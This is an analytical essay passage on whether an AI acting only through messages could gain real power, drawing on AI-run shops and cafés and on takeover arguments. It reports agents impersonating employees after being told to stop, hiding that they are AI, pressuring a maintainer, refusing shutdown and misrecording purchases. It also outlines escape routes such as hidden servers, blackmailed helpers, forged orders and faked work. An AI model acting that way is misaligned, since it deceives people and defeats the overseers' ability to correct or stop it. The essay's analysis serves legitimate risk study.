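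Claudius was still easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. While staff were choosing a name for an AI chief executive, one of them claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. Claudius believed this and announced that a human employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. The people running the project had to retake control. An AI general that believed unsupported claims in the same way could end up taking orders from the enemy.

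*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that humans could run the machine much better. AI agents have done worse with larger businesses. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired staff. It manages the shop by email and telephone and watches it through security cameras. The shop had made no profit by August (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). The website SFGate visited in September and found no customers (Slashdot, 2026, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*).

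Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona had more trouble with daily ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days did not order bread in time, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee explained that the model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and loses old orders when they no longer fit.

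By June, Mona had lost almost 94% of its starting 300,000 kronor (Nextgov/FCW, *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, 2026). Much of the early spending went on one-off setup costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), but sales have not made up for it. In November, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, 2026).

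Customers found the café amusing, and the baristas displayed Mona's oddest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. They also corrected its mistakes. Mona had ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, so they explained that the eggs would probably explode. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did so again under another employee's name. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna hid from some job applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would make hiring harder. Both agents acted as if people would cooperate less with an AI than with a human.

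Luna's authority over its own staff is also limited. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. As Stan notes, Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay.

The losses are weak evidence of what a much stronger AI could do, since cafés run by people often fail too, and better models have come out since Andon Labs opened the shop. More importantly, Andon Labs provided the lease, the money and the legal employer before either agent sent a message. Agents can also pay strangers for single errands through sites such as RentAHuman. Early jobs there were small, and some were not completed.

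An agent can also pressure someone who obstructs it. In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, free software for drawing charts, rejected an AI agent's code. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

### An AI compared with a general

A café manager does not need most of the strengths that could make an AI a formidable commander, such as the ability to run thousands of copies of itself.

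| Feature | Human general | Disembodied AI |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | One person with a staff | As many copies as its computers can run |
| Speed | Minutes or hours to write an order | Seconds |
| Attention | Knows a few dozen subordinates well | Could write to thousands of people individually |
| Fatigue | Needs sleep | None, but can lose track of long tasks |
| Standing | A rank that soldiers recognise | None, unless someone grants it or the AI borrows it |
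| Dependence | Food, shelter and guards | Electricity, networks and data centres that others own |
| Removal | Dismissal, arrest or death | Loss of its computers, accounts or passwords |
| Checking results | Reports and visits | Reports, cameras and other data |
| Proof of identity | Face, voice and known staff | Passwords and digital signatures |

The AI's greatest strength is probably that it can run many copies of itself. Copies could staff a whole headquarters, and they would not compete for promotion. But they would also share blind spots. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, partly to stop it from giving money away. Cash used the same underlying model, and it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. If each of ten inspectors has a 20% chance of missing a fault, all ten will miss it about once in ten million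 times when their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time when they are copies with exactly the same blind spot.

Current agents also struggle to handle requests from many people at once. About 25 journalists at Fortune asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson told Lichtenberg that it does well with a single task but "gets a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. Giving each task to a separate copy might help, but somebody would then have to coordinate the copies.

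An AI that could write to everyone would not need a long chain of command. With 90% reliability at each of five levels, the brigade's order had a 59% chance of getting through. An AI that wrote directly to every vehicle crew could beat those odds if crews carried out 90% of the orders they believed. But the crews would not know the AI as they know their platoon leader, so they might not believe it. If half of them believed the message, the chance that any given crew moved would be 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. About two-thirds of the crews would have to believe the AI for it to match the chain of command's 59%.

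An AI could get soldiers to obey it for a while by forging a real commander's orders. Suppose a soldier gains 1 by obeying a genuine order and loses 9 by obeying a forged one. Obeying is worthwhile only if more than 90% of orders are genuine. Soldiers will therefore obey if one order in twenty is forged, but if one in five is, they will stop and check, which also slows down the real commander. This means an AI could disrupt an army more easily than direct it.

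An AI with only digital channels would also have trouble finding out what people had done. A general can drive to the river and question the crews, but an AI would have to rely on whatever sensors were there, like the cameras Luna uses to watch its shop, and on reports from people who might be lying.

### Does intelligence turn into power?

Yudkowsky and Soares think digital access is enough for strategic leverage. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they argue that an AI on the internet could do anything a remote worker or a hacker could. They expect a sufficiently smart AI could also take over robots, by hacking or by deceiving people, because software limits today's robots more than hardware does. Companies might also put AIs in charge of fleets of robots voluntarily. A superintelligence might not need robots if it had a couple of helpers with access to a biology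 laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares think people who doubt this fail to imagine an AI even as resourceful as they themselves would be in its place.

The argument shows that an AI would have many ways to act, but not how often they would work. Most remote workers and hackers have no strategic leverage, so the argument depends on how much difference far greater intelligence would make.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that greater intelligence would give an AI as much power as people assume. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes mostly from other people's accumulated knowledge and from institutions such as banks. It also depends on his place in society, including his job and legal rights. An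 AI might lack both, and its earnings would probably go to its owners.

Grace also points out that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Money, allies, social standing and visible trustworthiness help people gain power too, and she sees no reason to assume that intelligence outweighs them all. Even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years.

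Differences between humans may be a poor guide to an AI that is far more capable than any of them. Grace anticipates this objection and argues that human abilities vary widely. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, while perhaps 400 to 2,800 separate an amateur from someone who moves at random. But this compares the human range with abilities below it, and a superhuman AI would be above it.

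Grace guesses that AIs would be better than humans at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, and she concedes that an AI the size of a society could match a society's achievements. Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would be that large, so her objection about individual intelligence largely doesn't apply to his argument. The copies would still need property, trading partners and rights, or some way to do without them.

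In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capabilities from its power, by which they mean its ability to change its environment. They think people can limit how much power they give AI systems, however capable the systems become. They also predict that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI did outdo professional canvassers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which is some evidence against this prediction. But only pennies were at stake, so the prediction may still hold when people have more to lose.

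Limits on AIs' power also have to withstand commercial pressure. A reader of Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, argued that there would be "extreme economic pressure" against forbidding AIs to spend money. Andon Labs gave Luna, an AI shop manager, a company card because the job requires buying stock.

Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad questions an earlier step, arguing in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that machine intelligence is unlikely to improve itself at an accelerating rate for long. Good ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If he is right, institutions would have more time to adapt to each advance. But AI has improved quickly since he wrote, and Karnofsky's scenario requires only huge numbers of systems with roughly human abilities.

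Lee also disputes that money and intelligence could quickly produce an army. In a comment under his article on Understanding AI, he argues that an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers could not simply start building killer robots, because most developed countries require a permit for a large factory and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops might produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

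A human front could meet the officials, and workers who made only one component might suspect nothing. Other readers thought an AI would not need factories, because people already follow instructions from software. Amazon warehouse staff pack the items listed by the system, and drivers follow Google Maps. An AI that took over these systems could send goods to the wrong places or cause traffic jams on election day. One commenter found the examples good but could not see how they would lead to taking over the world.

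The readers' examples show how an AI could do serious harm without anyone knowingly obeying it. But drivers would stop trusting the map after a few bad journeys, and engineers could turn the system off. To keep its influence, the AI would have to keep its changes too small for people to notice, which would limit what it could achieve. Lee's objection is therefore stronger against an AI building an army than against one quietly influencing decisions.

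On Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that people might not notice AIs with hostile aims, because the AIs could behave well until they had a good chance of winning, as many rebels do. Meanwhile, he says, companies and governments would give them more work and possibly control of weapons. He assumes that the AIs would coordinate with each other. A commenter on Lee's article doubted that even one AI could be fully aligned with itself, since individual people often are not.

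### Would humans have to lose?

Even if an AI gained great power, humans would not necessarily lose theirs. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes the power to do things from power over other people. A researcher who cured cancer might gain wealth, and with it the power to do more, while patients gained too. The usual argument that AIs will seek power is that money and technology are useful for almost any goal. That argument concerns the power to do things, and it does not follow that AIs will gain power over people.

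Bales describes three ways humans could lose power: AIs might dominate them, meaning control them illegitimately; people might become unable to build good lives for themselves; or humanity might lose its influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales thinks an AI would be more likely to cause the second and third losses if its goals were long-term and huge in scale, because even minor human interference could then seem like a threat.

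An AI would have a reason to control people if it needed their labour or feared that they would shut it down. It would have to be strong enough to control them but not so strong that it could ignore them, a range Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". He is unsure whether any AI would fall within it. An AI that acted only through messages would have to fall within it, because it would depend on people for all physical work. If it later gained enough robots to manage without people, it would leave the zone, and its power would no longer depend on their obedience.

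Within the zone, trade might serve the AI better than force, because people it attacked might try to shut it down with help from other AI systems. Suppose trade would bring the AI a certain gain of 40, while force would bring 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Force would be better only if it had more than a 40% chance of success. AI agents already bargain on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), one agent offered another $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

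Trade can also create leverage. Bales notes that critics accuse American-backed lenders and China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme of using economic ties to control other countries. An AI that supplied something a government could not replace might gain influence in the same way. If most AIs worked together, as Karnofsky fears, humans would have fewer AIs to turn to for help. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AIs, and that the case for expecting such AIs is still speculative.

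### Who controls the off switch?

A disembodied AI runs on computers that somebody owns. Suppose its developer can stop every copy on those computers within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In that time, a thousand copies each sending one message a second could send 35,000 more. The delay before anyone gives the order may be much longer, as it was at RCBC in Manila. The order also would not stop a stolen copy running on someone else's computers, or another developer's model that anyone can download.

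On Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that the threat of shutdown would hinder hostile AIs, but suggests ways around it. They could use promises or blackmail to recruit people to buy property and rent servers for a headquarters. The authorities might struggle to detect it because it would officially belong to humans. AIs might also stay on their developer's computers and fake the signs of useful work. In time, a headquarters might have enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

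Most of these methods would bring back the problem of finding reliable helpers. Hiding would also reduce the AI's advantage in numbers. A few rented servers might escape notice but could not run the hundreds of millions of copies that Karnofsky imagines. A large data centre needs scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so suppliers and inspectors would know where it was. More efficient software would ease this trade-off, and Karnofsky expects AIs to work on that.

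The owners might also be unwilling to switch the AI off, particularly if their business depended on it. The AI's refusal matters less. Vendo refused when a Fortune journalist asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, but Andon Labs presumably did not need its permission. Shutdown is also less final for an AI than death is for a general, because anyone with a saved copy can start it again.

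### Four levels of power

| Level | What an AI needs besides messages | Evidence that messages can achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing a person | Someone willing to read or listen | Strong for opinions and small gifts, weak for serious risks |
| Running an organisation | Money, a legal owner, and staff who accept its instructions | Good for humans who manage remotely, mixed for AI agents so far |
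| Bending a state | Something that officials need or fear | Mostly from leaders who already had an office or loyal followers |
| Holding on against organised resistance | Secure computers, supplies, and people or machines willing to use force | None for messages alone |

The argument from words loses most of its support at the third level. A customer or a barista has little to lose by going along with an AI, and the owner of the business wants them to. A state employs people whose job is to resist outsiders, and they can freeze accounts, issue contrary orders and arrest helpers. The jailed leaders of the PCC brought São Paulo to a standstill by telephone, but they had loyal members in the city who were ready to attack.

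Criminal hackers come closer to what a disembodied AI could do, since they can cause physical disruption without followers at the site. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid about $4.4 million. DarkSide had leverage because it had locked the company's data, and it used messages only to tell the company how to get the data back.

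Coercing a government proved harder. In April 2022 the Conti gang crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems and demanded $10 million, later raised to $20 million. It said it aimed to overthrow the government and urged Costa Ricans to protest in the streets to make their leaders pay. The president declared a national emergency, but the government refused to pay and stayed in office.

A more capable AI might find better targets, or blackmail a minister in private. A single concession would still be much easier to get than lasting control, because victims can repair their systems and investigators can look for the attacker. About a week after the Colonial Pipeline attack, DarkSide told its partners that it had lost access to its servers and was closing down. The FBI later recovered most of the bitcoin ransom.
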